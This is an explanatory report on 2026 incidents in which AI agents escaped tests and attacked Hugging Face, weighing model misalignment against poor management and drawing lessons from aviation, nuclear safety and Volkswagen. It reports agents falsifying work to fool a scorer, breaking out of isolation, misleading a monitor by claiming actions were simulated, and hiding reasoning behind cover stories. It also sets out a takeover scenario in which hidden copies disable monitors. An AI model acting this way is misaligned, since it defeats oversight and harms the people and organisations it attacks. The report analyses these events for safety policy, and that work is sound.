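The other explanation is that the models were misaligned and poor management only exposed the misalignment, since an ordinary program connected to the internet by mistake does not break into a company. METR found that OpenAI's instructions made it clear that agents should use only the intended flaw, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had falsified some of what they did. These were small trials, and the falsifications were aimed at the scorer rather than at people.

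The best evidence for misalignment comes from putting different models in the same situation, because differences in behaviour then come from the models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. In a simplified replay of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version that researchers had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

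Both causes were probably necessary, since Mythos 5 would have done no harm if the test had been well isolated or the model better behaved. Management was also partly responsible for the misalignment. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting systems they were not supposed to touch. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released a version without them because employees found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. The released version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, and Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake.

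The two explanations differ more about the future. If carelessness is the main problem, better isolation and monitoring should keep working as models improve, but if misalignment is, better models will find more of the gaps. OpenAI's case somewhat supports the second view, because the company had tested its isolation and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead one of its monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half.

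Capability mattered in OpenAI's test, because a less able model would probably have stayed inside it. It mattered much less at Anthropic, where the internet was open and the targets were poorly defended. The harm did not depend on superintelligence in either case, but it was also far below the threshold for large-scale harm. The incidents show that ordinary companies can lose control of AI agents for days, but not that they can cause a disaster with them.

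### How close this came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his arithmetic, was one of METR's investigators. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant that the number of agents, their cooperation, their ambition and their deceptiveness had all grown enormously. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group might recruit newer models and disable the monitors. It could then gain control of the company as people handed over more of the work, and eventually of governments that depended on its systems. Amodei drew his botnet forecast from the same incident.

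A sceptic can answer that Hugging Face lost some software and data, and that OpenAI shut the main model down within two weeks of the break-in. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power. They got in each other's way, crashed some of their own runs and spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never installed. Cotra's 50% is also an impression of how far behaviour has moved, and the remaining distance could be much harder to cover. A takeover would require the agents to keep control of computers, money and people or robots after humans began fighting back, and these agents showed no sign of being able to do that.

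The sceptic is right that the agents had little power. The small amount of damage is less reassuring, because it partly reflects what the agents were looking for. Agents with the same abilities might have done much more harm if they had believed their answers were in a hospital's computers. The agents in these incidents also made little effort to hide from people, which is one reason METR could reconstruct so much of what they did. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as easy to understand.

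## Would competent management be enough?

Better managers could have prevented most of the harm in the 2026 incidents, for instance by following up an alarm or checking whether a test machine was online. In his November essay, Dario Amodei argues that the risks of AI in general also depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small". For example, whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what it is doing, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

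Amodei does not expect everyone to choose well. Yudkowsky and Soares cite his estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for civilisation on the website of If Anyone Builds It. That figure is hard to reconcile with "very small" unless he thinks somebody may well choose badly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts without argument that excellent work and moderate caution will also be enough for much more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think no team could build a superintelligence safely with anything like present methods.

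These writers disagree mainly about how much anyone knows about making advanced AI safe. In 1900 even the best-run hospital could not cure tuberculosis, because nobody had discovered a drug that worked. It could still keep patients from infecting each other, which badly run hospitals failed to do. If developers already know roughly how to make advanced AI safe, competent management could be enough. If they don't, competent managers can limit the damage from present systems and refuse to build more dangerous ones, but they can't make a superintelligence safe.

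### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that had done dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and came to call such organisations *high-reliability organisations*. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations at sea as the most extreme of these. Jets take off and land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is very young and will soon leave for another posting.

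Nobody aboard an aircraft carrier knows every task needed to keep its planes safe. Rochlin and colleagues attributed the carriers' reliability to their history and continuity of operation as much as to their design. The Navy had been landing planes on ships for decades, and experienced sailors were always training new ones.

Rochlin and colleagues had expected a warship to run on formal orders and were surprised by how flexible it was. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could stop operations without asking anyone if he saw a danger, and officers did not punish a sailor who turned out to be wrong. In one often-repeated story, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day the commander praised the seaman in front of everyone. Thiokol's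 engineers had no comparable power to stop the *Challenger* launch the night before.

This is encouraging, but the researchers chose these organisations for their good records, just as investigators of disasters choose organisations that failed. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, adds that flight operations are only one part of what a carrier does, so they may not represent the whole ship, let alone the Navy.

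Reliability can also disappear quickly. In February 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced at speed to impress civilian guests and hit a Japanese fisheries training ship, killing nine people. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003), the sonar operator did not question the captain's actions, although the job required it. The newsletter describes a culture that went from high reliability to low within hours.

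### How flying became safe

Commercial aviation's safety record is better evidence because it covers a whole industry, including its bad airlines. The statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleague Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 the figure was one in 13.7 million. Flying had become about 39 times safer, even though both 737 MAX crashes fell in the later period.

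Much of this came from learning from mistakes that hurt nobody. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes from across the industry, and the regulator generally does not penalise people who promptly report an unintentional one.

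Even in aviation, organisations sometimes collect warnings and do nothing with them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in about three years, including 85 times when they were dangerously close.

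### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimism about high-reliability organisations against the record of the American nuclear forces. He found a long series of near misses in the archives, even though the case had seemed likely to support the optimists. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, and there had never been one.

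During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a miswired alarm sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed a war had started, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

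A more troubling case involved a safeguard. The United States kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could check whether the base was still there if the radar went silent. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

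Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide near misses or explain them away, which made it harder for the armed forces to learn from them. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's pessimism better than the Berkeley group's optimism. La Porte objected that he and his colleagues had described organisations that fail remarkably rarely, and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents. This is a fair correction, but a low failure rate is not reassuring if one failure could start a nuclear war.

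A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of accidental nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one. At 5% a year, the chance would have been about 10%. The absence of a war therefore rules out only very large risks. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so they can measure their risk directly. An AI developer could measure the risk of small accidents in a similar way, but it could not measure the risk of an existential catastrophe, just as nuclear forces cannot measure the risk of accidental war.

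### What AI developers have and lack

AI developers now have plenty of small failures to learn from, but their record of doing so since July is mixed. Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack, as a good airline would check its fleet after another airline's crash. But the companies have competitive reasons to keep details from each other, and they have no industry-wide reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

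They also lack the continuity that Rochlin and colleagues saw on the carriers. A landing this year is much like a landing last year, so what a sailor learned then is still useful. An AI company that spends a year learning how its agents fail will by then be running much more capable ones. Some lessons, such as checking the network connection, will still apply, but those about what agents can do may be out of date before anyone has written them down.

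The bigger problem is scientific. Aircraft engineers know why wings break and can test a wing until it fails. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, states that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Developers depend heavily on reading a model's written reasoning. According to the sources, some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, developers are losing an important way to monitor models just as the models become harder to understand.

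Airlines also answer to inspectors and accident investigators they did not choose. AI companies have only recently begun to let outsiders investigate them, and they still decide most of what those outsiders may see and publish, as METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

### When cutting corners pays

Airlines lose customers when their planes crash, so their interests mostly match their passengers'. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in other cases cutting corners helps companies compete. They consider whether the most reckless companies will be too incompetent to be a threat, and answer that Volkswagen and Boeing were among the biggest companies in their industries before their scandals and still are.

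Volkswagen's fraud took considerable skill. From 2008 to 2015, the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. One study estimated that the excess pollution from the cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. Conflicted management therefore caused large-scale harm here. Better-trained engineers would not have prevented the fraud and might have hidden it for longer.

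Volkswagen's fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured its cars' exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory. AI inspectors face a related difficulty, because some models can detect when they are being tested. But Volkswagen's engineers meant their cars to behave differently in tests, while an AI developer might fool inspectors without intending to.

The claim that cutting corners doesn't hurt a company is only partly true. Volkswagen paid more than €30 billion in fines and other costs, yet in 2016 it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. Boeing did much worse. It delivered 806 airliners in 2018, slightly more than Airbus, but only 348 in 2024, when Airbus delivered 766. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose companies that survived. Knight Capital, which lost its independence after its trading disaster, would not have supported their claim. Still, Volkswagen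 and Boeing were punished years after the decisions that caused the harm. A manager who expects to be rich or retired by then may not be deterred, and nobody could be penalised after a disaster that left no courts.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company whose leaders are conflicted especially needs staff who will object, which is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers attracted so much attention. The news came out on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

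OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and it did not publish the details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. They deny leaking a story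 to the press about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Any company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and a safety job is no excuse. But the letter describes an unprecedented investigation, during which OpenAI was still working out its policies. If that is accurate, staff could not have known exactly what they were allowed to tell METR. On an aircraft carrier, sailors know in advance that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake. After these dismissals, an OpenAI employee with a worrying finding might reasonably hesitate before showing it to an outsider, even if the company had good grounds for all three.

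### What the staff fear

Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Employees who understand the consequences of a release told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In this report's terms, these employees suspect their managers of both conflict and incompetence.

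The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly, and pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that point, because an unreleased model carried out most of it.

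Some of the executives have openly described their own conflict of interest. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, had 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies by September. They included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement warns that AI research may speed up until no one can control the results, and that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately set the pace of AI research.

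Competitive pressure limits what competent management can achieve inside one company, though executives who want to go faster could also use it as an excuse, since it puts the responsibility on everyone else. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and each would prefer that both spend three months on safety rather than neither. If each also fears losing its customers by waiting alone, both will skip the three months, however well they are managed. A rule requiring both to wait would give them the outcome they prefer.

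### Amodei's law and his critics

Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks even the best practice in the industry is "woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic's attempt to lead the race also makes its competitors build superintelligence faster.

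Amodei agrees that voluntary action is not enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the federal law Amodei proposes. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a model's release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

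The law would also require *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Korbak and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar public commitment. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks, but those supervisors don't always stop misconduct. The American regulator of national banks had examiners at Wells Fargo for years while its employees were opening unauthorised accounts. In 2017 the regulator admitted that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and had failed to follow them up properly. Evaluators can tell a government what is happening inside a company, but somebody still has to use the power to stop it.

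Critics accuse Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which means shaping rules or regulators to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The suspicion has some basis, because fixed compliance costs favour big companies. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million.

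The details of Amodei's proposal fit the accusation poorly. A waiting period hurts the leading company most. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. A company writing rules to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. Regulatory capture could still happen later if the regulator came to depend on the companies for expertise. The FAA, for example, let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.

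### How much time the delays buy

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of a plan by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the training delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

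Forecasters think these measures will slow AI down very little:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later (Lifland); superintelligence 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
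| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later (Lifland) |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, say waiting periods have little effect for a similar reason, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures are medians or single results from the AI Futures Project's model, whose recent forecasts have needed large corrections. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. But the estimates would have to be far too low for the delays to reach the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

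The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

These criticisms are about how much later dangerous AI will arrive, but the training delay had other purposes too. Anthropic wants to use the six weeks to protect the next model's files from theft and improve its alignment, which may make that model safer. This is the kind of operational excellence Amodei has in mind, and it is worth having if six weeks of good engineering can solve the remaining problems. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore requires an international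 agreement. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. However, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before announcing the delay, so its managers will make that decision with new shareholders watching.
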